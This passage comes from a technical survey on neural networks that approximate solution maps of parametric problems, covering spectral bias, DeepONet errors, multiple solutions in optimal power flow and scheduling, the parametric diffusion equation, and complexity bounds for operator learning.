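The calculation for linear models applies to any list of parameters. It shows that a model learns little about a parameter that barely varies in the training set, even when the true map is smooth. Suppose the true map is S(τ₁, τ₂) = τ₁ + τ₂, and the two parameters vary independently around zero with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, so their variances differ by a factor of 100. At t = 4.6, a linear model that starts at zero has learned 99 per cent of the effect of τ₁ but only about 4.5 per cent of the effect of τ₂. At τ₁ = τ₂ = 1, it predicts about 1.03 instead of 2. Yet its average squared error on the training distribution is below 1 per cent of the variance of the true solutions.

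Rescaling both parameters to the same standard deviation removes the difference in speed, but it doesn't help when the parameters vary together. In the earlier bookshelf example, load and temperature rise in step, so the data have no variance in the direction where one rises and the other falls, and the factor exp(−σ²t) stays at 1. A linear model whose weights start at zero learns half the load plus half the temperature, which is the flattest function that fits the data. If the initial weights instead make the model depend on the difference between load and temperature, training on these data leaves that dependence unchanged.

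For deep linear networks, *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) cites an earlier finding that the covariance of the input data also governs the learning rates. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull et al., 2025) extends the idea to nonlinear functions. It studies kernels that treat all input directions alike, as the kernels of very wide standard networks do. The eigenvectors of these kernels are approximately polynomials of the inputs, and each polynomial's eigenvalue is a constant set by its degree times the product of the variances of the inputs it contains.

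With variances of 1 and 0.01, the linear term in τ₂ has 1/100 of the eigenvalue of the linear term in τ₁. For the squared terms, the ratio is 1/10,000. Curvature in a parameter that hardly varies is thus even harder to learn than its linear effect. Karkada and colleagues proved the approximation for normally distributed data in certain limits and found that it also worked well for image datasets. Ordinary nonlinear networks learned polynomials of image data in the predicted order. These tests did not involve solution maps, but the mechanism depends on the inputs, not on what they represent.

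Whoever generates the training data can therefore influence which directions a network learns. This is easier here than in many other fields, because a solver can produce a solution for any parameter we choose. *Learning Where to Learn* (Guerra, Nelsen and Yang, 2025) optimises the training distribution to reduce the average error over a family of test distributions. Its methods improved accuracy over training with a fixed distribution, both for ordinary functions and for learned operators.

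### The two parts of a DeepONet's error

The Poisson map is linear, so we can't use it to test whether networks have trouble learning solutions that change rapidly with the parameter. Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, looked for this form of spectral bias in DeepONets. Their networks map the initial state of a system to its state at a later time, so the initial state is the parameter. The branch network takes this initial state as input and outputs the coefficients of the trunk network's basis functions.

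Heinlein and Taraz split the error into two orthogonal parts, so the squares of the parts add up to the total squared error. The trunk error is the part of the true solutions that no combination of the basis functions can reproduce. The branch error comes from choosing the wrong coefficients.

For the Korteweg–de Vries (KdV) equation, which describes waves in shallow water, the squared trunk error was about 15 times the squared branch error with ten basis functions, but only about a thousandth of the total with 90. Adding basis functions beyond about 50 did not reduce the total error further, because the branch network did not predict their coefficients accurately.

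To study the branch network separately, they replaced the trunk network with fixed basis functions, ordered by how much of the variation in the training solutions each one captures. Each branch output then has a known target, namely one coefficient as a function of the initial state. If spectral bias affects the branch network, coefficients that change rapidly with the initial state should have larger errors.

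The loss complicates this test, because it gives more weight to coefficients whose basis functions capture more variation. Only about the first ten coefficients became much more accurate than a prediction of zero with plain gradient descent, compared with about 30 with Adam. Heinlein and Taraz therefore created artificial data in which they could set the frequency and importance of five coefficients independently. When all five were almost equally important, the network learned the slowly varying ones better, whatever their position in the list. When the first coefficient counted 55 times as much as the last, the network eventually learned the important ones even if they varied rapidly.

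On data from the KdV equation and Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, coefficients with higher estimated frequencies had larger errors. The errors were large on both training and test data, so the network had failed to fit these coefficients, as spectral bias would predict. But the slowly varying coefficients also had the most weight in the loss, so the correlation doesn't show how much spectral bias and the weighting each contributed. Estimating the frequency of a function from scattered points in many dimensions is also difficult, and Heinlein and Taraz treat their estimates only as rough trends.

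When every coefficient had equal weight under plain gradient descent, the training errors fell for all coefficients, but the test errors of the least important ones stayed close to those of predicting zero. A milder reweighting worked best with plain gradient descent, while Adam worked best without reweighting. Separate branch networks for each coefficient fitted the training data better than one shared network with the same number of weights, but had a slightly higher test error, because sharing weights made the less important coefficients generalise better.

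Spectral bias does not explain the results for the advection–diffusion equation, which describes a substance that drifts and spreads out. Neither the estimated frequencies nor the test error varied much between coefficients. The network overfitted, matching the training solutions well but doing much worse on new ones. This is surprising because it had 900 training examples. The solution map is linear and each initial state is a sum of 20 sine waves, so 20 independent examples are enough to determine the map completely.

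Heinlein and Taraz suggest that the network could memorise the data more easily because the solutions span only 20 dimensions, one per basis function, but they have not tested this. The number of parameters describing each input may also matter. The initial states for the KdV and Burgers equations combine only five sine waves, so 900 examples would fill a grid with almost four values along each axis. With 20 waves, 900 examples would not fill a grid with even two values along each axis. Training on new initial states at every step, as Ainslie and colleagues did with their loads, would show how much of the error comes from sparse coverage.

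## Power flow and scheduling problems with several solutions

The Poisson map is linear, but a single limit on the solution is enough to put a kink in a solution map. Suppose that an operator wants a generator's output y to be as close as possible to a target τ, and the generator can't produce more than 1. The problem is to minimise (y − τ)²/2 subject to y ≤ 1, and its solution is

S(τ) = min(τ, 1).

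A ReLU network can represent this map exactly with one hidden unit, as 1 − max(0, 1 − τ). The map's slope changes once, by 1, so the minimal-cost formula for two-layer ReLU networks gives it a cost of 1.

Training still has to locate the kink. If the nearest training parameters are 0.8 and 1.2, a straight line between their solutions gives 0.9 at τ = 1, where the correct value is 1. The function containing this line bends by 1 in total, as the true map does, so a preference for little bending doesn't favour either. Halving the spacing of the training parameters only halves the largest possible interpolation error near the kink, whereas it quarters the error for maps without sharp corners.

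### Kinks where the active constraints change

A constraint is active if the solution lies exactly on its limit. In a quadratic program, the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear:

minimise ½ yᵀQy + cᵀy subject to Ay ≤ b + Fτ.

If Q is positive definite, there is only one solution. Suppose we know which constraints are active there, and collect their rows in A₁, b₁ and F₁. The solution then satisfies

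Qy + c + A₁ᵀμ = 0 and A₁y = b₁ + F₁τ,

where μ contains one non-negative multiplier for each active constraint. Both equations are linear, so y and μ change linearly with τ (if the rows of A₁ are independent). This continues until a multiplier reaches zero or the solution reaches another limit. In the generator example, the multiplier is τ − 1, so the limit stops being active when τ falls to 1.

These conditions are linear inequalities in τ, so all parameters with the same active constraints form a polyhedron. *Partially-Supervised Neural Network Model For Quadratic Multiparametric Programming* (2025) calls this polyhedron a critical region. The solution map is linear within each region and has kinks at the borders. Linear programs also have piecewise linear maps, but these can jump if the parameter affects the costs. Suppose a grid needs 100 MW, and either of two power plants could supply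 all of it. One plant charges 50 per megawatt-hour and the other charges τ. The cheapest solution uses only the second plant at τ = 49 and only the first at τ = 51.

With m constraints there can be up to 2ᵐ sets of active constraints, each applying in its own region of parameter values. Exact methods have to find the region that contains a given parameter, and *A Neural Network Framework for Discovering Closed-form Solutions to Quadratic Programs* (2025) notes that they are typically restricted to problems of moderate size. A network can skip this search, but it needs training data on both sides of the important borders between regions. *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies* (2025) chooses additional training problems by looking for changes in the active constraints that alter the solution's sensitivity to the parameter. This significantly reduced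 the largest prediction errors in a power-flow problem.

### When the power-flow map is continuous

AC optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet a given electricity demand. The parameter is the load at each bus, or node, of the grid, and the solution consists of voltages and generator outputs. The power on a line depends on products of the voltages at its two ends, so the balance equations are nonlinear and the problem isn't convex. A simplified version, DC optimal power flow, uses linear equations, and its solution map is piecewise linear.

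Pan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *DeepOPF*, state a theorem that the solution map of the full AC problem is continuous and has second derivatives almost everywhere if the set of loads is closed and bounded and every load has exactly one optimal solution.

The usual argument for continuity starts with a sequence of loads that approaches some final load. The corresponding solutions stay within a bounded region, so a subsequence approaches some point. If that point is optimal for the final load, it must be the only optimal solution, so the map can't jump there.

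The point is optimal only if the feasible region also changes continuously. Suppose we minimise y, which must either satisfy y² ≤ −τ or lie in the interval [2, 3]. As τ rises to zero, the lower part of the feasible region shrinks to the point y = 0 and then disappears. The solution is unique throughout but jumps from 0 to 2. Power grids may have such jumps too, because Bukhsh, Grothey and colleagues, in *Local Solutions of the Optimal Power Flow Problem*, found networks whose feasible region consists of separate parts. A continuous map can also be infinitely steep, like the cube root in the double well at λ = 1, so the theorem doesn't provide a finite L for the error bound.

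In their experiments, Pan and colleagues assumed that the solver always produces a unique map and trained a network to imitate it. They used grids with 30 to 2,000 buses and varied each load by up to 10 per cent. The network's solutions differed in cost from the solver's by less than 0.1 per cent, and at least 99 per cent of them met all the constraints. On the largest grid, the method was 123 times as fast as the solver. These are good results, but the test loads came from the same range as the training loads.

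### Two valid solutions for one load

A battery and a wire are enough to show what can happen without uniqueness. Suppose a 1-volt battery supplies a device through a wire with a resistance of 1 ohm. If the voltage at the device is v, the current is 1 − v and the device receives a power of v(1 − v). A demand of 0.16 watts has two solutions, v = 0.8 and v = 0.2. In general, a demand of p has the solutions

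v = (1 + √(1 − 4p))/2 and v = (1 − √(1 − 4p))/2.

Suppose half of the training examples contain the higher voltage and half the lower, in random order. The average of the two voltages, 0.5 for every demand, then minimises the expected squared error. If a network learns this average, the device always receives 0.25 watts, which is 56 per cent too much when the demand is 0.16 watts. If only a tenth of the examples contain the lower voltage, the prediction at that demand is 0.74 and the device still receives 20 per cent too much power.

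Both solutions vary smoothly with the demand until they merge at p = 0.25, a simple example of a bifurcation. The network's prediction is constant, so it is smooth too. Smoothness of the network and of each solution is therefore not enough to make the prediction accurate. The error bound has a large ε because the prediction is wrong even at the training parameters. At p = 0.16, it is 0.3 away from either solution.

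A lower limit on voltage would exclude v = 0.2 in practice, but it doesn't always leave a single solution. In the University of Edinburgh's *Two Bus Network*, one generator supplies one load through one line, and two local solutions have voltages within 5 per cent of the nominal value. The university's *Test Case Archive of Optimal Power Flow (OPF) Problems with Local Optima* reports that their costs differ by 3.18 per cent. It also lists two local solutions for a modified 39-bus grid, with costs that differ by 115 per cent. Bukhsh and colleagues showed that standard solvers do converge to such local solutions.

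*DeepOPF-AL* (2022) describes the same danger for AC optimal power flow. When the training data mix points from different solution maps, a network can fail to learn a valid map and produce inferior solutions. The cost of such a prediction can be misleading. A prediction can easily cost less than the optimum if it doesn't meet the demand, and even a valid one can cost less than the solver's solution if the solver returned the more expensive of two local solutions.

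### Training data that jump between solutions

Solvers often mix solutions unintentionally because they may use random numbers, stop at a time limit or break ties arbitrarily. Two almost identical problems can then receive very different solutions. Kotary, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Learning Hard Optimization Problems*, studied how this affects training.

Suppose that 0 and 1 are both optimal for every τ, and that the training solutions alternate between them at τ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Any function through these eleven points has average slopes that alternate between 10 and −10, so the absolute changes in its slope add up to at least 180. If the training solutions are all 0, a constant function fits them and the sum is zero. Kotary and colleagues use the same sum to bound the error from replacing a piecewise linear function with one that has fewer pieces.

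Kotary and colleagues found that networks trained on volatile solutions learned functions that varied much less than the data, even when the networks were arbitrarily large. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can represent any piecewise linear function of one variable if it has about as many units as the function has pieces, so a lack of units can't explain the result. Spectral bias, the tendency to learn smooth functions, could explain it, although Kotary and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. If it is responsible, it makes the network average the solutions instead of following any of them.

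Their remedy is to choose solutions that are consistent with each other. They sort the training problems by parameter, solve the last one, and work backwards. For each earlier problem, they look for the solution closest to the one just found, among those at least as good as the solver's own. In job-shop scheduling, where each job consists of tasks on different machines, they created 5,000 versions of each problem by slowing one machine by different amounts. The network predicted the start time of every task.

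The table compares networks trained on ordinary and consistent solutions. The error is the distance from the training method's own reference solutions, measured as a percentage of average task duration for scheduling and in megawatts for power flow. The cost gap is the relative difference in total schedule length or generation cost, after a correction that makes the prediction feasible.

| Problem | Error, ordinary | Error, consistent | Cost gap, ordinary | Cost gap, consistent |
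|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 jobs, 20 machines (ta25) | 193.9% | 23.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 jobs, 20 machines (yn02) | 153.2% | 38.9% | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 20 jobs, 10 machines | 309.4% | 12.4% | 18.0% | 2.2% |
| 20 jobs, 15 machines | 330.4% | 19.9% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 jobs, 10 machines | 1,090.0% | 51.2% | 28.5% | 4.5% |
| 89-bus grid | 89.17 MW | 2.78 MW | 20.1% | 0.83% |
| 118-bus grid | 36.55 MW | 0.54 MW | 3.80% | 0.36% |
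| 300-bus grid | 157.3 MW | 2.27 MW | 22.9% | 0.12% |

The errors in the table partly exaggerate the improvement, because a good schedule can be far from an arbitrarily chosen reference schedule. Kotary and colleagues also measured how long a leading solver needed to find schedules as short as the networks' own. It took 13 to 27 seconds to match the networks trained on ordinary solutions and 45 to 550 seconds to match those trained on consistent ones, so training on consistent solutions did produce better schedules. Generating the consistent training data also took less time, 13.2 hours instead of 280, because each solution provided a starting point for the next problem.

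The power grid experiment used duplicated renewable generators, so that a solver could choose between identical machines. In the ordinary data this choice was arbitrary, while in the consistent data it was always the same. The experiment isolates the effect of ambiguity well, but it doesn't show how much ambiguity typical grid data contain.

Jore and Liu (2026) prove in *Bifurcation Models* that choosing arbitrarily between solutions can produce a map that is discontinuous everywhere that there are several solutions, even if each solution is locally Lipschitz in the parameter. In a toy problem, they switched between two solutions on 64 successive intervals. The test error was 10.6, compared with 0.0028 for a model whose starting point determined which solution it found.

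Another experiment used an Ising problem, which assigns +1 or −1 to every node of a weighted graph to minimise the energy. Reversing every sign leaves the energy unchanged, so each optimal assignment has an equally good opposite, and the average of the two is zero at every node. A network trained on a solver's assignments reached an average energy of −0.513 on the training graphs but only −0.092 on new ones. The same architecture reached −0.979 on the training graphs and −0.983 on new ones when the training loss was the energy itself, with a penalty on values other than +1 and −1. That loss doesn't depend on which of several good assignments a solver would return.

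Training on the energy also changed how the network responded to small changes in the edge weights. In at least 80 per cent of the tests, its output stayed the same to three decimal places. In the most sensitive 5 per cent, the output changed by at least 38 times as much as the edge weights. The network trained on solver assignments, by contrast, was sensitive to small changes on most graphs.

### Three ways to obtain a single-valued map

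Choosing consistent solutions is the simplest repair, because it changes only the training data. It works best when several solutions are equally good. In the example with two power plants, only one solution is optimal on each side of τ = 50, so no choice of optimal training solutions can remove the jump. The example is also a counterexample to part of Kotary and colleagues' justification for their method, which is that nearby problems usually have nearby solutions, including in linear programs with varying costs.

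With several parameters, a consistent choice of solution may be impossible even if all the solutions are equally good and change smoothly. Suppose the parameter is a direction in the plane with angle α, and the two optimal solutions are directions at α/2 and α/2 + 180°. If we start at α = 0 and follow the solution at 0° as the parameter turns through a full circle, we arrive at 180°, although the problem is the same as at the start. Every choice of solutions must therefore jump somewhere on the circle. This couldn't happen in the experiments of Kotary and colleagues, because each varied a single quantity, either the slowdown of one machine or a common factor for all loads.

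*DeepOPF-AL* instead gives the network the solver's starting point as an additional input. A deterministic solver always returns the same solution for the same load and starting point, so the map from these two inputs to the solution is single-valued. For the battery, Newton's method finds the higher voltage from any start above 0.5 and the lower voltage from any start below it. The map still jumps at a starting voltage of 0.5, but a user can avoid the jump by always starting at 1.

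In simulations on standard test grids, the published version, *DeepOPF-AL* (2023), produced solutions noticeably closer to optimal than a recent network of the same size did, with similar speed and feasibility. It also used more training data, which must cover combinations of loads and starting points instead of loads alone.

A network can also learn a single step of a solver instead of the final solution. Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees*, use this approach to control solar inverters. Their network takes the current settings, the measured voltages and currents, and the operating limits as inputs, and predicts how to change the settings. The exact step is the permitted direction closest to the downhill direction of the cost, much as min(τ, 1) is the permitted output closest to τ. It is the unique solution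 of a quadratic program and, under mild conditions, locally Lipschitz in its inputs. (The learned proximal operator of Li and colleagues is a repair of the same kind.)

On a 93-node grid, the step network, trained on 60,000 examples, had a mean squared test error of 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. A network that predicted the final solution directly, trained on 80,000 examples, had an error of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵. The two networks had different targets, so their voltages are a better comparison than their errors. The direct network exceeded the upper voltage limit for much longer. It also had the lowest cost of the methods compared, because it made smaller corrections than were needed to stay within the limits.

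Ajeyemi and colleagues don't attribute this difference mainly to multiple solutions. They point out that a direct network can have trouble even when its training data consistently use high-voltage solutions, because it applies its errors straight to the grid. The step network receives new measurements after each step and can correct earlier errors. Each step took 0.0026 seconds, while a conventional solver took 0.771 seconds for a full solution.

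They also prove a limit on how far the voltages and currents can exceed their permitted ranges. The limit depends on the network's largest error over the whole region of training inputs, which they assume is bounded. A low average test error doesn't establish such a bound. The bound from the nearest training parameter could, but it requires the Lipschitz constants of both the network and the exact step, and the smoothness of the step helps only with the step's own constant.

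Exact solver steps can also refine a rough prediction. Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, analyse a method that stores solutions for some parameters, starts from the nearest one and takes a few gradient steps. For strongly convex problems, they prove that additional steps can replace stored solutions. If each step halves the relevant error and there are two parameters, five steps cut the number of stored solutions needed by a factor of about 1,000. This result doesn't carry over to a prediction that averages several solutions. For the battery, Newton's method can't start from the averaged prediction of 0.5, because it divides by 2v − 1, which is zero there.

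### Models that keep several solutions

Users sometimes want several solutions instead of one. In *Generative Learning for Solving Non-Convex Problem with Multi-Valued Input-Solution Mapping*, Liang and Chen (2024) train a network to produce a distribution of solutions for each parameter. The network defines a differential equation that carries random starting points to likely solutions, so different starting points can lead to different solutions. Its solutions were significantly closer to optimal than those of recent networks that predict a single solution, with similar speed and feasibility.

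*FMOPF* (2026) applies a related method to AC optimal power flow. It compresses the solutions, then learns to generate them in compressed form, because earlier diffusion models that worked directly with voltages and generator outputs lost accuracy and didn't scale beyond medium-sized grids.

Jore and Liu prove that a model of this kind doesn't need a discontinuous update. Suppose the solutions are τ − 1 and τ + 1. Moving part of the way towards the nearer one gives an update that jumps when y = τ. The update

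y → y − 0.1(u³ − u), where u = y − τ,

is smooth and has the same two stable end points. Under weak conditions, Jore and Liu show that some update that is Lipschitz in the parameter can recover every solution, and that almost every starting point leads to one of them. The final solution, for a fixed starting point, is then locally Lipschitz at almost every parameter.

Training may still fail to find more than one solution. On the Ising graphs, the energy-trained network found an average of 13.6 different assignments from 20 starting points, but the same approach always led to a single solution for the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a material separates into two phases. Jore and Liu then added a reward for differences between the outputs. With one setting of this reward, the model produced about 16 distinct outputs per problem, but they satisfied the equation less accurately, with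 a mean squared residual about six times as large.

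## The parametric diffusion equation and general Lipschitz operators

The steady diffusion equation has none of the multiple solutions that complicate power flow and scheduling. It has exactly one solution for every permitted parameter, and that solution changes without jumps or kinks. The equation is

−∇·(a∇u) = f, with u = 0 on the boundary.

The equation can describe a metal plate with a cold edge, where u is the temperature, a is the conductivity at each point and f is the heat supplied there. It also describes flow through porous ground, the example Kovachki and colleagues use, with a as the permeability. The source f is fixed, so the solution map takes a to u. Doubling a halves u, so this map is nonlinear, unlike the Poisson map from load to sag.

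### How steep the diffusion map can be

Suppose that no coefficient in the family falls below some α > 0. To find a Lipschitz constant, we multiply the equation by a function v that is zero on the boundary and integrate by parts:

∫ a ∇u·∇v = ∫ f v.

Let |∇v| be the square root of the integral of the squared gradient. Let F, the size of the source, be the largest value of ∫ f v among functions v with |∇v| = 1. Setting v = u gives α|∇u|² ≤ F|∇u|, so |∇u| is at most F/α.

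Now let u′ be the solution for another coefficient a′. Subtracting its equation from the first gives

∫ a ∇(u − u′)·∇v = −∫ (a − a′) ∇u′·∇v.

With v = u − u′, the left side is at least α|∇(u − u′)|², and the right side is at most max|a − a′| · |∇u′| · |∇(u − u′)|. Since |∇u′| is at most F/α,

|∇(u − u′)| ≤ (F/α²) · max|a − a′|.

The map therefore has a Lipschitz constant L of at most F/α². The argument does not require the coefficient to be smooth in space, so the plate may consist of several metals with sharp borders between them.

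A rod with constant a and f = 1 shows that the bound can't be improved. The equation −au″ = 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 has the solution u = x(1 − x)/(2a), which peaks at 1/(8a). The difference between two solutions has size exactly F|a − a′|/(aa′), which approaches the bound when both coefficients are close to α. The peak changes at a rate of 0.125 per unit of a when a = 1, and 1,250 per unit when a = 0.01.

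### Five solutions are enough

Suppose a runs from 1 to 2 and we know the peak exactly at n values of a, called nodes. Let p be the polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through the values of 1/a at the nodes. The relative error of p, 1 − a·p(a), is a polynomial of degree n that is zero at every node and equals 1 at a = 0, so the nodes determine it completely.

The best nodes, called Chebyshev nodes, lie closer together near the ends of the range. With them, the largest relative error is 1/3 for one node, 1/17 for two, 1/99 for three, 1/577 for four and 1/3,363 for five. Each extra node reduces this error by a factor that approaches 3 + √8, or about 5.8.

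Five nodes give the peak to within 0.000037. Linear interpolation would need about 30 equally spaced training parameters for the same accuracy. Reusing the nearest known solution, which relies only on the Lipschitz constant, would need about 1,700.

Polynomials work so well here because 1/a is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point of the range. The improvement per node depends on how close the range comes to a = 0, where 1/a is infinite. For a range from a₁ to a₂, the factor is

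(√a₂ + √a₁) / (√a₂ − √a₁).

If the range starts at 0.01 instead of 1, the factor falls from 5.8 to 1.15, and a relative error below 0.1 per cent takes 54 nodes instead of five. (If we used 1/a as the parameter, the map would be linear and a single solution would determine it.)

A similar series exists when the coefficient varies in space. Suppose we know the solution u for a and want the solution for a + h. Let w₀ = u, and let each wₖ₊₁ solve the diffusion equation with the old coefficient a and the source ∇·(h∇wₖ). Adding these equations shows that the sum w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + … solves the equation for a + h. By the same argument as for the Lipschitz bound, each term is at most max|h|/α times as large as the one before. If |h| is at most α/2 everywhere, each term is at most half as large as the previous one, and the series converges quickly.

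The argument also works for complex values of h, so the solution map is holomorphic (complex-differentiable). The extrapolation theorem in *Into the danger zone* applies to suitable holomorphic maps.

### Which parameters matter

With many parameters, even a convergent power series can have too many terms. As a simplified model, suppose that each parameter yᵢ has an influence bᵢ and that the coefficient of a product such as y₁²y₃ is b₁²b₃. With 20 parameters that all have influence 0.1, there are 1,771 products with a coefficient of at least 0.001. If the influences are instead 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, there are only seven: 1, y₁, y₁², y₁³, y₂, y₁y₂ and y₃. Adding more parameters in this pattern doesn't change that number. A map can thus depend on infinitely many parameters and still be easy to approximate if their influence falls quickly enough.

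Geist, Petersen and colleagues (2020), in *Numerical Solution of the Parametric Diffusion Equation by Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well networks perform on different families of coefficients on the unit square. The networks had 11 layers, with 300 units in each hidden layer, and differed only in the number of inputs. The output was the solution at 10,201 grid points. For each family, they trained the network with Adam for 40,000 epochs on 20,000 random parameters and tested it on 5,000 others from the same range, so the tests measure interpolation.

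They built the coefficients in four ways:

- a sum of sine waves, where wave number i has weight 1/i, 1 or i
- a chessboard, where each square has its own coefficient
- separate discs on a poorly conducting background, where each disc has its own coefficient and, in some tests, its own radius
- a polynomial in the position, replaced by 0.1 wherever it is lower

The table gives the mean relative error, which includes errors in both the solution and its gradient. The lowest coefficient is the lower bound on the conductivity.

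| Family | Lowest coefficient | Number of parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves, weights 1/i | 1 | 2 to 20 | 0.32% to 0.43% |
| Waves, equal weights | 1 | 2 to 20 | 0.36% to 0.59% |
| Waves, weights i | 1 | 2 to 20 | 0.39% to 3.85% |
| Chessboard | 0.1 | 4 to 25 | 0.57% to 3.22% |
| Chessboard | 0.01 | 4 to 25 | 0.66% to 6.78% |
| Chessboard | 0.001 | 4 to 25 | 1.09% to 23.96% |
| Discs, fixed radii | 0.0001 | 4 to 36 | 0.40% to 1.10% |
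| Discs, variable radii | 0.1 | 8 to 50 | 3.30% to 9.09% |
| Discs, variable radii | 0.0001 | 8 to 50 | 6.07% to 14.23% |
| Clipped polynomials | 0.1 | 6 to 91 | 1.71% to 7.58% |

The number of parameters alone does not predict the error well. With 20 parameters, the error was nine times as large when the weights of the waves rose as when they fell. The clipped polynomials with 91 parameters had a third of the error of the hardest chessboard, which had 25 parameters. Geist and colleagues describe the error as almost flat in the number of parameters p for the falling weights, growing logarithmically for the clipped polynomials, and growing as a power of p for the rising weights, the chessboard and the discs.

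The Lipschitz bound doesn't reliably predict the error either. For discs of fixed radius it is F/α² with α = 0.0001, a hundred times larger than for the hardest chessboard, but the errors were far smaller. A likely reason is that a disc that conducts a hundred times better than its surroundings has almost the same temperature throughout, so raising that ratio to a thousand hardly changes the solution. About 99 per cent of the randomly drawn discs had a ratio above a hundred, so the solution map was nearly flat over most of the range.

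Letting the radii vary raised the error from 0.40 to 6.07 per cent with four discs and a background of 0.0001. When the edge of a disc moves slightly, the conductivity changes by a large amount on a thin ring, so max|a − a′| doesn't become small and the Lipschitz bound gives no useful limit. The temperature gradient jumps at the edge, so it also changes by a large amount on this ring. The ring's area is proportional to the movement δ, so the root-mean-square change in the gradient is of order √δ. The map from radius to gradient is therefore continuous but infinitely steep, like the cube root in the double well. Geist and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it fits their results.

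### Does the error show a curse of dimensionality?

The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth of the effort needed for a given accuracy as the number of parameters rises. Geist and colleagues conclude that none of their families suffers from it, because no error grew exponentially with p. But when the number of training points is fixed, the curse need not appear as exponential growth in the error. With 20,000 points on a grid, the spacing is about 0.08 in four dimensions and 0.67 in 25. The error of a method that merely reuses the nearest solution would therefore grow about eightfold, less than it grew for the hardest chessboard.

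The change in error with more data is a better test, and they report it for some families. For the chessboard with nine squares, going from 10,000 to 20,000 training parameters cut the error by at least half, whatever the value of the lowest coefficient. In nine dimensions, doubling the number of training parameters shortens the typical distance to the nearest one by only 7 per cent, so the network must have used more of the map's structure than its Lipschitz constant.

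For discs of variable radius with 18 parameters, the same doubling cut the error by 17 per cent with the better-conducting background and 11 per cent with the other. Geist and colleagues found that a straight line fits the relation between error and sample size well in each family. However, the slopes differ too much to support their inference that sample size affects all families alike. The chessboard's advantage over the variable discs would probably grow with more data.

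### The network or the map

The polynomial calculation suggests that much of the network's success is due to the solution map. For a single coefficient with a range of length 1, the error of polynomial interpolation falls with each added node by a factor of 1.86 if the range starts at 0.1, 1.22 if it starts at 0.01 and 1.07 if it starts at 0.001. The network's errors on the chessboard also rise as the range starts closer to zero, so the problem seems to be hard for the network for the same reason that it is hard for polynomials.

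Geist and colleagues explain their results by the problem's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of basis functions needed to approximate every solution in the family by a weighted sum, to a given accuracy. Kutyniok and colleagues had earlier bounded the necessary network size by an expression that grows only with low powers of this number. The bound depends on the set of solutions, and any method that uses such a basis can benefit from a small intrinsic dimension.

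Research on holomorphic operators supports the same conclusion. Lanthaler (2024) reports in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* that Cohen, DeVore and Schwab first showed that polynomial expansions approximate these operators efficiently, and that later work proved similar rates for neural operators. Adcock, Maier and Parhi (2026), in *Towards Sharp Minimax Risk Bounds for Operator Learning*, cite a proof that the error in learning holomorphic operators from noisy data can fall as a fixed power of the number of samples. It is unknown whether that power is the best possible when the inputs are functions.

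Good results on the diffusion equation are therefore weak evidence for implicit regularisation, since a method with no training can exploit the same smoothness. Geist and colleagues didn't compare the network with a polynomial method or vary the optimiser, so we can't tell from their study whether implicit regularisation improved the results.

### Counting training parameters

Suppose we know only that a map is Lipschitz with constant 1, and we want an error of at most 0.1 everywhere. Each parameter runs from 0 to 1, and we measure the distance between two lists of parameters by the largest difference between corresponding entries. The known solution at a training point is then accurate enough to reuse anywhere within 0.1 of that point. With a single parameter, each training point covers an interval of length 0.2, so five cover the whole range.

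With two parameters, each training point covers a square with sides of 0.2, so we need 25 points. With ten parameters we need 5¹⁰, or about 10 million, and with 20 we need about 95 trillion. With ten parameters, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of points by 1,024.

No cleverer method can manage with fewer. Suppose the data are all zero and some point lies at a distance r from the nearest training parameter. The function that gives the distance to the nearest training parameter fits these data and has Lipschitz constant 1, and so does its negative. At the chosen point their values are r and −r, so any prediction is wrong by at least r for one of them. This holds for a network with the strongest possible preference for smooth functions too. (The slow rates for flat minima of ReLU networks with many inputs have a different cause, and arose even for a linear target.)

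More derivatives lower the bound on the number of weights a network needs, as long as the number of parameters is finite. If a map of p parameters has s bounded derivatives, a ReLU network with about ε^(−p/s) weights can reach an error of ε. With ten parameters, halving the error multiplies this bound by 1,024 for s = 1, by 32 for s = 2 and by 2 for s = 10. When the parameter is a function, p is infinite, so p/s is infinite for any finite s and extra derivatives don't improve the bound.

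### The curse of parametric complexity

Lanthaler and Stuart (2025), in *The Parametric Complexity of Operator Learning*, turn this observation into a theorem about network size. They consider input functions of the form

u = A · (y₁e₁ + 2^(−β) y₂e₂ + 3^(−β) y₃e₃ + …),

where each yⱼ lies between 0 and 1, the eⱼ are fixed functions such as sine waves, and β > 1. A larger β means that the later waves are weaker, which roughly corresponds to smoother inputs. The network may first apply any linear map that turns the input function into a finite list of numbers. A ReLU network then processes the list.

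They prove that for every r there is a map with r derivatives, from these functions to a single number, that is very hard to approximate. Any such network with an error of at most ε for all inputs needs at least

exp(c · ε^(−1/((β + 1 + δ)r)))

weights, once ε is small enough. Here δ can be any positive number and c is a positive constant. For β = 2 and r = 1, the exponent of ε is close to −1/3, so reducing the error by a factor of eight squares the bound. If the bound is 1,000 weights at one accuracy, it is a million at an error eight times smaller and 10¹² at an error 64 times smaller. With r = 2, squaring the bound takes a 64-fold reduction in the error. Additional derivatives weaken the bound but leave it exponential.

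The proof starts from functions of D variables, for which an earlier theorem by Yarotsky gives a lower bound on the network size. The input functions above contain a D-dimensional box for every D, but the sides of the box shrink as D grows. After accounting for this, Lanthaler and Stuart obtain a lower bound of roughly

(D^(r(1+β)) · ε)^(−γD/r),

where γ is a positive constant. Choosing D so that the bracket equals 1/e turns this into exp(γD/r), and that D grows as a power of 1/ε. The remaining work is to combine the hard functions for all D into one map, as a weighted sum.

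The theorem applies to DeepONets, and Lanthaler and Stuart prove a variant for Fourier neural operators. The output is a single number, so the difficulty comes entirely from the input.

### Counting bits instead of weights

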